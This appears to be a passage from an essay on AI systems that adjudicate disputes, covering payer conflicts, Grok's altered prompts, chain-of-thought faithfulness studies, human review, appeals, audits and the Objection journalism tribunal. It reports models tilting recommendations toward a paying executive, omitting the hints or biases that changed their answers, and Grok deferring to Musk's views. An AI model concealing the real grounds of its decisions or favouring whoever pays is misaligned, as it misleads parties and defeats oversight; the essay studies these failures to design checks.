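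Putting the bonus at risk increased the recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points when the model reported to the chief executive and by 4.3 when it reported to the auditor. The 3.8-point difference is weak evidence by itself ($p = 0.065$, one-sided), but a follow-up supports it. In the follow-up, the model reported to the chief executive throughout, and the increase was 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's own and 4.2 when it was a colleague's. Three of the eight models showed no significant response to the chief executive's bonus, and all eight are fairly old.

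In the four models still available, the response to the bonus fell from 9.7 points to 1.9 when an instruction named the bonus as a conflict and told the model to disregard it. A general request to identify conflicts had a smaller and less certain effect. An AI adjudicator's prompt should therefore not mention who the customer is. If the file makes that obvious, the prompt should name the interest and tell the model to ignore it.

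Even a prompt that never mentions money can favour the payer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites earlier research in which models acting as judges tended to confirm a hypothesis suggested in their prompt. "Check this complaint about a false story" is therefore a worse instruction than "Decide whether the engineer warned the manager", because it already calls the story false.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

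In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. As Finke and Casper recount, Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, confirmed that someone had changed the prompt. He blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed the instruction. While it was in place, a user who asked Grok about Musk's accuracy would have received an answer based on a filtered set of sources.

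In May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change and started publishing its system prompts. In July, the company added a line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. It removed the line a few days later, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages.

Soon afterwards, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza. The published prompt contained no instruction to do this. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that it was xAI's product and had looked for what the company or Musk thought. xAI then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. When Finke and Casper later gave Grok 4.3 a blog post about the episode, it dismissed the behaviour as a passing quirk and praised xAI's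 openness.

An owner can also ask for changes openly. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that after Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk apologised for the answer and promised to fix it. By the next day, Grok was naming low birth rates instead. Both answers are opinions rather than findings of fact, but the episode shows how quickly an owner can change what millions of users read.

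### What each remedy closes

| Remedy | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding or a levy | The link between one ruling and one payment | The payers' joint hold on the budget |
| Random assignment of the operator, investigator or model | Shopping for a friendly decider | A lean that all the candidates share |
| Flat fees | Extra pay for a win | Repeat business, and skimped work if the fee is too low |
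| Disclosed prompts | Hidden standing instructions | Bias from training, and instructions added for a single case |
| Fixed model versions | A quiet switch that suits a customer | A bad first choice |
| Outside audits | Tilted rulings from any cause, if the auditor samples and recognises them | Cases that nobody brought, and the auditor's own payer |

Random assignment does the most to weaken the influence of repeat business, because a customer who can't choose the decider can't reward one with more cases. It requires several candidates that use different models, since drawing at random from three operators that all use the same one would achieve little. Customers could also still leave the scheme altogether.

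Disclosing prompts and fixing model versions take little effort, and they work best together. A party learns little from a published prompt if the model can change at any time. The operator should also log the exact prompt used in each case and give both sides a copy, since the prompt in a particular case could include a sentence that the published one doesn't.

No remedy in the table stops a payer from choosing its cases or advertising only its wins. To prevent this, an operator needs a public register of every case filed, with its outcome, and a rule that nobody can withdraw a complaint after seeing a draft ruling. The register can leave out names where privacy requires it and still show that a company lost 19 of its 20 cases.

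Outside audits cover the most channels but are easy to do badly. If an operator tilts ten rulings and an auditor reinvestigates a random 20% of all rulings, as the back-checks did in Gujarat, theches of the sample including at least one tilted ruling is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Recognising a tilted ruling is harder, because a single disagreement could be an honest difference over thin evidence. The auditor should check whether the disagreements mostly favour the paying side, using the same coin-toss calculation as a swap test.

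The auditor also needs the operator's actual software. When Maier and colleagues first rebuilt the flight experiment from its written description, they measured a sponsored rate of 4.7%, where the original results implied about 65%. The model grading the answers had run out of space to reply, and their program had recorded the missing replies as "unclear". An auditor whose software had the same fault would have cleared a badly compromised system. An operator that chooses and pays its own auditor also recreates the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

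Ownership is the hardest source of influence to remove, because no fee structure changes who profits. Disclosing it helps parties who can refuse the adjudicator, such as two companies choosing a tribunal together, but would have done little for a cardholder whose contract already named the Forum. An operator that sends disputes about itself to another adjudicator should therefore do the same with disputes that affect its owners.

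## Checking the reasons, the human review and the appeal

If the reporter in the care-home case loses, she probably can't rerun the operator's software or find out who its customers are. She has the written reasons and whatever review the operator offers.

### What the reasons are for

Reasons let the loser contest a ruling. If the adjudicator rejected the employee's account because he was off work that day, the reporter can look for his timesheet. Reasons also help a reviewer find a mistake, such as a misread date, without redoing the whole case. And they bind later cases. If one unnamed employee's word was not enough for this newspaper, the next newspaper should get the same treatment or an explanation of the difference. A language model doesn't remember its earlier rulings, so the operator has to supply them or test for consistency.

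*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), which concerns appeals over public contracts in Poland, states that a justification should give the legal basis, explain how the facts met or failed its conditions, set out each side's position and reach a reasoned conclusion. Models tended to cite irrelevant or non-existent provisions, so the paper's system limited the justification to provisions and facts it had already extracted from the file.

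A true reason for a ruling may not tell the losing side how to change the outcome. Suppose the newspaper loses, and the reason given is that the employee was unnamed. The reporter persuades him to be named, but the newspaper loses again because he had only heard about the warning from a colleague. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studies this problem in explanations of refused requests. When several grounds would each justify a refusal, fixing one doesn't change the result. A ruling should therefore list every ground that would have been enough by itself.

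### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Because a model writes its answer in order, reasons that come after the verdict can't have produced it. Many recent models first write out long reasoning, which the parties usually don't see. That reasoning may have produced the verdict, or it may rationalise an answer the model had already reached.

Researchers run a kind of swap test, then check whether the model's reasons mention the detail that changed its answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

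| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Working and final answer | 32.4% |
| Working only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the final answers would find no mention of the hint in about two thirds of these cases. Someone who also read the working would find no mention in 12%. The models varied widely, with a "working only" share of 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Young searched for keywords, so a match shows only that the hint came up, and the model may not have given it as a reason. Some models might also have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint.

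In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences and checked whether the written reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer. For every model, it did so less often when the information came from a retrieved document than when it was in the user's own message, with a gap of 8 to 77 percentage points. Evidence in a dispute mostly reaches the model as documents, so the retrieved-document result is the relevant one. Warning the models that their reasoning would be monitored didn't reliably close the gap.

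The same problem appears when models make decisions about people. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven models decide on job, loan and university applications, then changed one detail at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified the applicant as belonging to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. Given two applications with identical finances, it treated the debts as an insurmountable concern in the first and as outweighed by good credit in the second.

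AI judges can also be influenced by things their stated reasons leave out. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six older models to choose between pairs of answers carrying invented labels. Swapping the labels "old" and "new" shifted GPT-4o's choices between factual answers by 30 percentage points, but its reasons never mentioned the labels. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned them about half the time, yet their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

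A correct legal citation is weak evidence that an AI model's verdict depended on the authority it cites. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) required seven open-weight models to name the authority behind each verdict, and they named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of outputs. The researchers then kept the facts and changed the authority. In a test on confidentiality agreements, the models changed their answers only 50% to 66.7% of the time on the 12 questions where the new authority should have changed them. Ordinary error explains part of this, since the same models got between 58% and 77% of the contract questions right.

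However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research finding that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. The written steps probably matter when a model calculates whether the engineer could have reached the care home between two other jobs, because that takes several steps, but deciding that an employee seems credible may take only one. Most of these experiments also used open-weight or older models, and none used a live dispute.

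A judge's stated reasons may not be the real ones either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, lists studies of anchoring, confirmation bias and bias against outsiders among judges, and a judgment is unlikely to mention any of these. One could argue that reasons therefore only have to be good. I agree when they are conclusive. If the engineer's diary proves he was abroad, it does so whatever led the model to its ruling. But when the evidence is thin, a fluent writer can make a respectable case for either side, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the same debts, so a respectable case is not much evidence that the ruling is right.

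### What a reader can still check

A reader who can't trust the reasons as a history of the decision can still test them as an argument:

- Citations. Open each document and see whether it contains the quoted words and supports the conclusion. Software can do the first half by searching the file for every quotation and rejecting those it can't find.
- Treatment of each argument. List the points each side made and mark where the ruling answers them. If it ignores the owner's best point, he has a ground for review whatever the model's real reason was.
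- Whether the verdict follows. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, AI judges checked other AI systems' work and could inspect the evidence themselves. A false note about an expert's earlier verdict overturned up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In about 70% of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge reached the right conclusion in its own words and then ruled against it. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, also reports small models whose reasoning and output come apart.
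- Consistency with like cases. Find earlier rulings that turned on the same point, or run a pair of cases that differ in one detail, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. This is the only check on the list that can expose an influence the reasons leave out.

### What makes human review real

A reviewer needs enough time, access to the evidence, the power to change the result, and no penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

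The Los Angeles courts show what happens when reviewers have too little time, even without AI. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff must check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that staff attorneys spend four minutes on a case, though the average file is about 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it, another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first.

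The research assistants who did the audit spent 14 minutes on each case. The court receives up to 30,000 such requests a year, so reviewing them all at that pace would take about 7,000 hours instead of 2,000. An operator that promises human review should be able to show a similar calculation for its own caseload.

The operator's design of the review process determines how much power reviewers have and whether they are penalized for disagreeing with the model. A reviewer who can only approve a draft or send it back to the model can't change the result. A reviewer who can approve with a click but must write a page to disagree has a reason to approve, especially if she has an hourly target. The operator can remove that incentive by requiring a written explanation either way.

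If reviewers rarely change the drafts, the drafts may be good or the reviewers may be approving them without proper checks. The operator can find out which by adding old cases with deliberately wrong drafts to the queue. If reviewers correct 18 out of 20, the review works. Public confidence can't replace this test, because Chen and colleagues found that people's sense of fairness hardly depended on how closely the human looked.

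Few operators can afford to have a person review every case, so they have to choose which ones to send. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns against choosing the cases on which the model is least confident in content moderation. A model's confidence can be highest on the posts that people disagree about most, such as satire and reclaimed slurs, so the cases that most need a person would not reach one. Dussert proposes sending the cases on which several AI judges disagree. That is probably a better signal, but it misses mistakes that the judges share, so the reviewer should also see some unanimous rulings chosen at random.

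### Deciding before or after seeing the AI's draft

Reviewers who see the AI's view first may adopt its mistakes. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five people reviewed AI-made video adverts with an AI judge's findings on screen. On 60 of the adverts, the majority marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. When two reviewers checked the same adverts with the findings hidden, they marked 26% on average. Reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's findings about products, although only 46% of them matched the labels people gave without seeing the findings. The AI may have pointed out some real faults that the unaided reviewers missed, but that alone could hardly explain so large a gap.

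Other experiments found people too reluctant to take AI advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including medical diagnoses, judgements of news headlines and predictions of rearrest. People adopted correct AI advice that contradicted their own judgement only 34% of the time, and kept their own correct judgement when the advice was wrong 80% of the time. They may have responded differently from the advert reviewers because they were comparing the advice with a view of their own, whereas the reviewers had the AI's findings in front of them from the start.

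Berger and colleagues compared this advisory arrangement with one in which a person and the AI decide independently, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement. The independent method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so some of the gain may come from the extra person. The comparison also recombined decisions people had already made, rather than testing the method live.

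The advantage depends on how good the AI is. When the AI was right, which was 77% of the time, the independent method beat advice by 10.4 points. When the AI was wrong, it did worse by 11.9 points, because people tend to find those cases hard too and the tiebreaker often made the same mistake. On these figures, the two methods would break even if the AI were right about 53% of the time:

$$\frac{11.9}{10.4 + 11.9} \approx 0.53$$

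An AI adjudicator may do little better than that on its hardest disputes, so an operator shouldn't assume the 4.45-point gain would apply to those disputes.

Seeing the AI's work first can also help reviewers. Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students review debt files and showed half of the students AI recommendations with quotations from the file. Those students were right on about 94% of requirements, compared with 88% for the others, and took 26% less time. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided.

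The students were mostly looking for facts in documents, such as the date of the last payment, and could check a quotation in seconds. A quotation can't settle whether the employee is believable. A sensible arrangement is to give the AI's page references at the start to the reviewer, or to the arbitrator who signs an AI-drafted award, and to show her the AI's verdict only after she has written down her own.

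### Who should hear an appeal

An appeal to the same model with the same record usually produces the same ruling, and any change is probably due to chance. Rerunning the model makes more sense if the loser has new evidence, such as the engineer's diary.

Suppose that a model gets a share $p$ of $N$ rulings wrong, every loser appeals, and the second ruling replaces the first. If the second decider has the same error rate, the number of wrong rulings it corrects is

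$$N\,p\,(1-p)(1-\phi)$$

where $\phi$ is the correlation between the two deciders' errors. It also spoils exactly the same number of right ones. With 1,000 rulings and an error rate of 10%, a rerun of the same model with a correlation of 0.9 would correct nine rulings and spoil nine. A different model with a correlation of 0.391, the average that Kohli measured, would correct 55 and spoil 55. Both leave 100 wrong rulings.

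A second model is more useful for flagging cases for human review. In this example, the two models disagree on about 110 cases. If a person reviews those cases and gets 80% of them right, wrong rulings fall from 100 to 67. The remaining errors are the 45 cases both models got wrong and 22 that the reviewer gets wrong. Real appeals should do somewhat better than the formula suggests, because people who receive a wrong ruling have more reason to appeal.

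| Kind of appeal | What it can correct | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same record | Chance variation | The model's regular mistakes |
| Different model, same record | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | Shared mistakes and missing evidence |
| Fresh decision by a person | Both kinds of mistake, and gaps she can fill by asking questions | Her own mistakes, and deference if she reads the ruling first |
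| Review of procedure alone | Missed notice, undisclosed evidence, conflicts of interest | A wrong finding that followed a sound procedure |

The person hearing a fresh appeal can take steps that neither model took, such as phoning the lift company. Her time is expensive, which is another reason to require the loser to identify an error or offer new evidence before she hears the case. Review of procedure, the only kind IPSO offers, is cheap and would catch a notice sent to a dead email address.

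Whoever decides the appeal should reach a view before seeing the first verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, even a remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work overturned about a tenth of the AI judge's correct verdicts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, a one-line warning to distrust earlier verdicts reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned by the confident expert's note from 18% to 5%. But it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected, from 30% to 12%. A decider who reads the first ruling only after reaching her own view, and then explains any difference, can keep a correct view and still correct a wrong one.

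### How many rulings to audit

Appeals correct errors only in the cases that someone brings. An operator needs an auditor to reinvestigate a random sample of its rulings to find out how often they are wrong.

Suppose the auditor checks 100 rulings and finds no wrongful finding, meaning one that the evidence doesn't support. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of such a clean sample would be $0.97^{100}$, or just under 5%. The audit therefore rules out rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, but it is compatible with almost 30 wrongful findings in every 1,000 rulings. The sample needed to rule out rates above $r$, if it turns out clean, is

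$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

For a rate of 1%, the auditor needs a sample of 299 rulings. If one of them contains a wrongful finding, the sample has to grow to 473 to support the same claim.

An audit may prove less than its size suggests. If only 40 of the 100 rulings went against a publisher, the audit rules out rates above about 7% for publishers. And if the auditor recognises only half of the wrongful findings she looks at, the 3% limit becomes about 6%. That miss rate is plausible. In the Los Angeles experiment, students caught only half of the defects in the record of who had owned the debt, with or without AI help, although there were only six such defects.

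Auditing only the appealed cases is cheaper, but it can give a badly wrong error rate. Suppose a system makes 1,000 rulings, of which 800 are default findings against people who never took part. It gets 80 of the default findings and ten of the other 200 rulings wrong, so its true error rate is 9%. Forty people appeal, all from the group that took part, and eight of them are right. An audit of the appeals would put the error rate at 20%. An operator that divided successful appeals by all rulings would advertise 0.8%. Neither figure would show that most of the mistakes are in default findings.

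In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over debts respond, and researchers found the errors in the default judgments by looking at cases that nobody had contested. An auditor should therefore take separate random samples of default and contested rulings and weight the results by how common each kind is.

Appeal rates are also a doubtful measure of quality. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to receive an AI assistant with one of two kinds of training, or training without the assistant. Districts with more judges who had the assistant and training in its use resolved more cases, and appeals fell slightly. They take the drop in appeals as a sign that quality did not suffer. It is some evidence of that, but losing parties may also appeal less when a ruling is better written, and the writing improved slightly.

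### What the record must hold

None of these checks is possible unless the operator keeps a record of each case. It should include:

- the exact model, version and settings
- the system prompt, with any instruction added for that case
- every document the model received, in the same order and form, including search results
- every vote and every run, including any that the operator discarded
- the model's working, if the developer supplies it
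- the AI's draft, the final ruling, and each edit with the editor's name and the time
- the notices sent and the replies received.

Discarded runs belong on the list because an operator could otherwise rerun a case until it got the answer it wanted. If a model rules for a customer in 10% of runs, the chance of at least one such ruling in ten runs is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. The edits show whether the human reviewer changed anything, and the times show roughly how long the review took. An exact copy of what the model received helps a reviewer detect submissions that parties designed to sway the model.

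Both sides should receive the record, without anything that would identify a confidential source. The operator should deposit a copy with someone else on the day of the ruling, so that nobody can alter the record after a complaint. Developers withdraw old models, so by the time of an appeal, the stored record may be the only way to find out what the system did.

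## Journalism: the Objection tribunal

Objection, the company that charges people to contest published claims, said in its launch announcement that it would publish the documents, the investigators' findings and the rebuttals in each case. Its founder, Aron D'Souza, a lawyer, led the legal campaign against Gawker, a news and gossip site that had run unflattering articles about the technology investor Peter Thiel. Thiel secretly paid for the wrestler Hulk Hogan to sue Gawker over a sex tape it had published. The jury awarded Hogan $140 million, and Gawker went bankrupt in 2016. Thiel has also invested in Objection. D'Souza said that the new company "industrializes" what he and Thiel did to Gawker, and that it could finish in 72 hours a process that would take five to ten years in court.

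### From launch to withdrawal

Objection opened on April 15, 2026. Six days later, Gary Baum of The Hollywood Reporter got an email saying someone had objected to an article he had published five years earlier. His account, excerpted in beSpacific's *Peter Thiel-Backed Tribunal Is Putting Journalists on Trial*, describes a web page called "Sackler v Baum (2026)" with a clock counting down to a verdict. The objector was Michael Sackler, an heir to the Purdue Pharma fortune and a self-styled ethical investor. According to *New Peter Thiel-backed venture lets anyone fight the press like a billionaire* (Smith, 2026), Baum's article quoted an inequality researcher who said Sackler was "seeking an identity makeover". Baum replied that his magazine stood by the article.

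According to its *How It Works*, Objection requires a specific, falsifiable statement and will reject vague opinions. The makeover remark is closer to an opinion than to a claim that documents could disprove. Another early case concerned Senator Bernie Sanders's claim that Benjamin Netanyahu is a war criminal, which is largely a question of law.

By then the company had published verdicts in two cases it had created to demonstrate the system. In both, the statement was ruled false. One was the blogger Candace Owens's claim that Brigitte Macron is a man. The other was a 2021 claim on CNN that the podcaster Joe Rogan had promoted a "horse dewormer, Ivermectin" for Covid-19. Objection's summary explained that Rogan had discussed the human medicine that doctors prescribe, not the veterinary product. Vets do use ivermectin to deworm horses, so the verdict depends on what CNN's words meant. The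 claim was false if it meant that Rogan recommended the animal version, but if it was a sneering description of the drug, it was unfair and harder to call false.

The Intercept's *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* examines a third case the company started itself, "The Public v. Hannah Broughton". Broughton had reported in the Mirror that Amazon workers had to work around a dead colleague. She had taken the story from another outlet, The Western Edge, and credited it. The evidence on the case page included other publications' retellings but not the original article. D'Souza answered that repetition is no defence to defamation. That is broadly right in English law, but an investigator who wants to know what happened in the warehouse should still start with the original article. The case's title is also a problem, because a company that brings a complaint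 in the public's name and then rules on it is judging its own complaint.

In late May the company took the site down, with a notice that it was "rebuilding for an epistemic and primary sourced future". D'Souza told The Intercept that customers wanted more complex investigations and would pay much more for them. Later coverage, such as the July public-radio segment *Objection* (Here & Now, 2026), was still about Baum's email. The description of the procedure below comes mostly from the company's help pages, and a rebuilt Objection may work differently.

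### Choosing the statement and its meaning

An objector submits an article, video or podcast, software extracts the factual claims, and the objector picks which ones to contest. The objector need not be the person the story is about. The Daily Beast's *Why Trump's Weird Billionaire Pal Is a Threat to Freedom* points out that a competitor or a stranger could file. According to SAN, objections have no time limit. Baum's article would have been too old for an English defamation claim or an IPSO complaint. Those time limits exist partly because reporters lose notes and sources forget things, so an old story may be hard to defend even if it is true.

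The objector must then write down what the words mean, which Objection calls the most critical step. The care-home owner might write that the story accuses him of knowingly putting residents in danger. The newspaper might say it accused him only of having had two warnings. The software offers alternative meanings only after the objector has written his own. The story's author can dispute the objector's version later, but that version is still the starting point. An English judge can fix one meaning before the parties argue about the truth. Objection needs an equivalent step, because otherwise the tribunal could call the story false over an accusation the newspaper never made.

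### Notice, silence and default findings

The author has 24 hours to respond. Objection emails her if the objector supplied an address, and Objection says the objector can also send a link by direct message or social media. A reporter on a long flight could miss the whole period. IPSO's timetable allows several weeks. Even if Objection gave authors two weeks, it would be much faster than a court.

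An author can offer a correction, a retraction or an apology, which ends the case early if the objector accepts it. The care-home owner could insist on a public verdict even if the author offers a good correction that might end the same complaint at IPSO.

Objection's *Declining & Default Judgment* provides for a default finding against an author who declines to take part or doesn't respond, as long as the objector's case clears "a minimum threshold of credibility and strength". The page doesn't specify how high the threshold is. If the objector's evidence falls short, the absent author can win by default. If an author drops out during the evidence stage, the ruling is based only on what the objector and the investigator submitted.

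The threshold is a real protection, and English courts can give default judgments without a similar check on the evidence. But Objection, unlike a court, has no legal authority over a reporter who never agreed to its procedure.

The public record of a default finding lists the author as "notified but chose not to participate". If the notice went to a dead email address, the permanent record contains a false statement about a reporter. The company could avoid this by recording only when and how it sent the notice, and that it received no reply.

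Salon's *Thiel-backed AI project to block bad press looks like a bust* (2026) argued that the tribunal can't judge journalism if reporters refuse to take part. Franz Wild, editor-in-chief of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, also told Smith that he doubted journalists would engage with it. Default findings let the company keep publishing verdicts anyway, but as more reporters refuse, more of those verdicts will rest on one side's evidence.

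### Evidence, votes and the burden of proof

Investigators apply to work on a case, and the company assigns them. Under Objection's *Evidence & Standards*, investigators and parties can submit official records, datasets, credible reporting and firsthand testimony given in a voice deposition. They can explain what the evidence means, but the rules ban "advocacy or persuasive argument". The ban might reduce the advantage of a party with a good lawyer, which would be useful because skilled advocacy can sway AI judges. But Fuller thought adjudication must let parties present both proofs and reasoned arguments, and the ban, applied strictly, would rule out the arguments. The reporter in the care-home case, for example, may need to argue that it is suspicious that the lift company lost one job sheet and kept all the others.

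Five models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and Google, then vote for "true", "false" or "insufficient evidence". Objection's *How AI-Powered Judgments Work* adds that another system, the Judicial-Purpose Transformer, instructs the panel in order to "eliminate biases and hallucinations", though no instruction is known to do that. If the instruction is biased, all five models may share the bias. Five votes can also split 2–2–1 among the three options, so the parties need to know beforehand how the company would count such a split.

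Objection uses the civil standard of proof, which it gives as 51%. Who bears the burden of proof is much less clear. Objection's *Glossary* places it on the author, but the *Author FAQ* says that content is "presumed as published until evidence demonstrates otherwise", which seems to place it on the objector. *Understanding the Verdict Categories* says that if the evidence is insufficient, neither side wins or loses definitively.

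Suppose the only evidence of the second warning is the unnamed employee's account, and the owner denies it. Under the glossary, the newspaper has not proved its claim, so the verdict would be "false". Under the FAQ, the story stands. Under the page on verdicts, the result is "insufficient evidence". A court or an arbitrator could work with any of these rules, but the parties need to know which one applies before they decide what evidence to look for.

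### A score for each journalist

Each ruling changes the author's Honor Index. Objection describes this in *Honor Index* as a long-term reputation score from 0 to 1,000 that covers accuracy, sourcing quality, consistency and good-faith participation. Neither IPSO nor a court gives individual reporters a running score.

D'Souza compared the index to the Michelin Guide and to university league tables. But Objection examines the stories that objectors choose, while Michelin picks which restaurants to inspect. A reporter who covers billionaires will attract more challenges than an equally accurate one who reviews gardens. A ruling in an author's favour raises her score, so an accurate reporter might benefit from frequent challenges, but only if she has time to answer each one within a day. If she ignores them, default findings can lower her score even though she has published nothing false. Readers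 therefore can't use the score to separate her accuracy from her willingness to deal with the company.

The company says that a few mistakes won't ruin a journalist's score and that a pattern of inaccuracy will show. That could be true if the score were based on a random sample of the journalist's articles, but objectors will tend to pick the stories that annoyed them most.

### Appeals

Objection's *Can I appeal an outcome?* says any participant can appeal "under one of three conditions" but lists only two: new evidence and a procedural failure, such as a conflict of interest. During the appeal, the company labels the ruling "in course of appeal", a practice other operators should copy.

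The new-evidence ground would let the care-home owner use the engineer's diary if it turned up a year later. But the page limits this ground to facts that "were not available" at the first review, so a reporter who had notes in her desk and missed the 24-hour deadline might not qualify. Neither ground covers the most common complaint of a losing party, that the tribunal had all the evidence and weighed it badly. IPSO has the same gap, but a committee of people has already considered the evidence in its cases.

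Objection lists human oversight among its safeguards against abuse. A losing author would need to know who the reviewer is, whether they have read the file and whether they can change the verdict.

### What the fee buys

The objector pays for the whole case. Objection's *Pricing* says 70% of the fee goes to the investigators whose evidence "materially supported" the outcome and the platform keeps the rest. The table applies the 70% share to the packages in Objection's *Understanding Pricing and How Costs Are Calculated*.

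| Package | Fee | Investigators' share | Who investigates | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | $2,500 | $1,750 | Early-career researchers | None |
| Professional + Protection | $5,000 | $3,500 | People from journalism, law enforcement and intelligence | 50 counter-posts a day, ending 24 hours after the verdict |
| Elite + Full Protection | $15,000 | $10,500 | Former FBI, CIA and NSA staff | 200 counter-posts a day for 30 days after the verdict, plus press distribution |
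| Concierge | Custom | 70% | As Elite, with a founder involved | As Elite |

Sources give different figures for the lowest fee. Smith, SAN and Novara Media's *A New Startup Lets Rich People Use AI to Target Journalists* (2026) all give $2,000. The help pages give $2,500, and The Intercept found $2,500 and $5,000 on different parts of the website. The company may have raised its prices after the launch. According to the launch announcement, investigators can earn up to $10,000 per case, slightly less than 70% of the Elite fee.

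A $2,500 verdict and a $15,000 verdict go into the same permanent record and affect the same index, although a much less experienced person may have gathered the evidence for the cheaper one. Courts, by contrast, don't promise a better fact-finder to claimants who pay more.

The counter-posts are automated replies to social media posts about the objector, giving the latest details of the case. An Elite customer can get up to 6,000 of them in the month after a verdict. In the Professional package, up to 150 go out before the verdict and 50 after it, if they start when the case is filed and the case takes three days. Readers would therefore see most of these when the only news is that someone has paid to make an accusation. IPSO publishes its ruling once, and the complainant can't buy more publicity from it.

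### What the fee rewards

An investigator gets paid for evidence that supports the outcome, whichever side wins. This avoids the crudest source of bias, a bonus for rulings in the customer's favour, but it gives investigators a reason to guess the ruling and collect evidence for it.

Suppose an investigator in an Elite case thinks the tribunal is 70% likely to call the care-home story false, and he already has enough evidence on that side to be paid if it does. Finding evidence for the newspaper as well would earn him the fee in the other 30% of outcomes, so it is worth at most

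$$0.3 \times \$10{,}500 = \$3{,}150$$

In an Essential case, the same search is worth $525, so he has little reason to try tracking down the lift engineer if it would take a week. The objector has also had more time to put evidence into the file, and if the author hasn't responded, nobody is gathering any for her. In those cases, "false" will usually be the likely outcome and therefore the safer one to work towards.

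An investigator may also search honestly for a week and find nothing. That work is valuable because the tribunal learns from it that the evidence is missing. The company's reading of its own rule determines whether the work "materially supported" a verdict of "insufficient evidence". A flat fee, like the one in the Gujarat experiment, would pay for a careful search regardless of the result.

Objection replies in its *Objector FAQ*, "Objectors fund a process. They do not control it." The pricing page adds that objectors control neither the investigators' conclusions nor their pay. I think the reply is correct but incomplete. The company holds the money from the start, and an objector who loses can't take it back from the investigator. The polluting plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors, which gave them more power than objectors have.

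The objector still chooses the statement, its initial meaning and the quality of the investigation. The company also depends on objectors for its fees. *The website putting journalists on trial* (Roush, 2026) reports that D'Souza told Baum his ideal customer is someone like Sackler, who has "low distribution but high wealth". Such customers are unlikely to keep paying $15,000 for verdicts that the press was right. Thiel's investment raises a separate conflict of interest, since the tribunal could have to rule on a story about Thiel or one of his companies.

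An author who wins gets nothing from the split. In an English court, the loser normally pays most of the winner's costs, which discourages weak claims. At Objection, a rich objector risks only his fee, while the reporter loses working time even if the verdict is "true". The company says the fee filters out frivolous challenges. It probably deters people who would struggle to find $2,500, but it won't deter a billionaire with a grudge.

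### Unnamed sources

The tribunal gives the most weight to evidence closest to the event, such as emails and transaction records. Anonymous sources without a "traceable origin" rank lowest, The Intercept reports, and the evidence rules exclude anything nobody can verify. D'Souza accepts that unnamed sources "sometimes speak truth to power" but has a serious argument that they also let journalists make accusations nobody can test. He adds that science manages without them. The care-home owner faces an accusation he can't test, since he can't show that the employee has a grudge without knowing who the employee is.

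Wild warned that the tribunal might misjudge a story unless reporters handed over information that could endanger their sources, something even courts don't generally require them to do. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, gave SAN the example of The Atlantic's report on the FBI director, Kash Patel. The report accused him of excessive drinking and unexplained absences, citing more than two dozen people, all unnamed. Patel strongly denies the claims and has sued for $250 million. Ruane thinks the public would not get such reporting without protection for sources. D'Souza thinks this is exactly the kind of dispute Objection should decide.

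His comparison with science works better for a single source than for two dozen. Suppose each unnamed account is weak evidence, only 1.5 times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. Five independent accounts would multiply the odds by $1.5^5$, or about 7.6, and move an even chance to 88%. A rule that discards each account because it is weak would lose this combined evidence. But the accounts may not be independent, since five colleagues can repeat the same rumour. Someone has to ask the reporter and her editor how each source knew, because a ranking by type of source doesn't show this.

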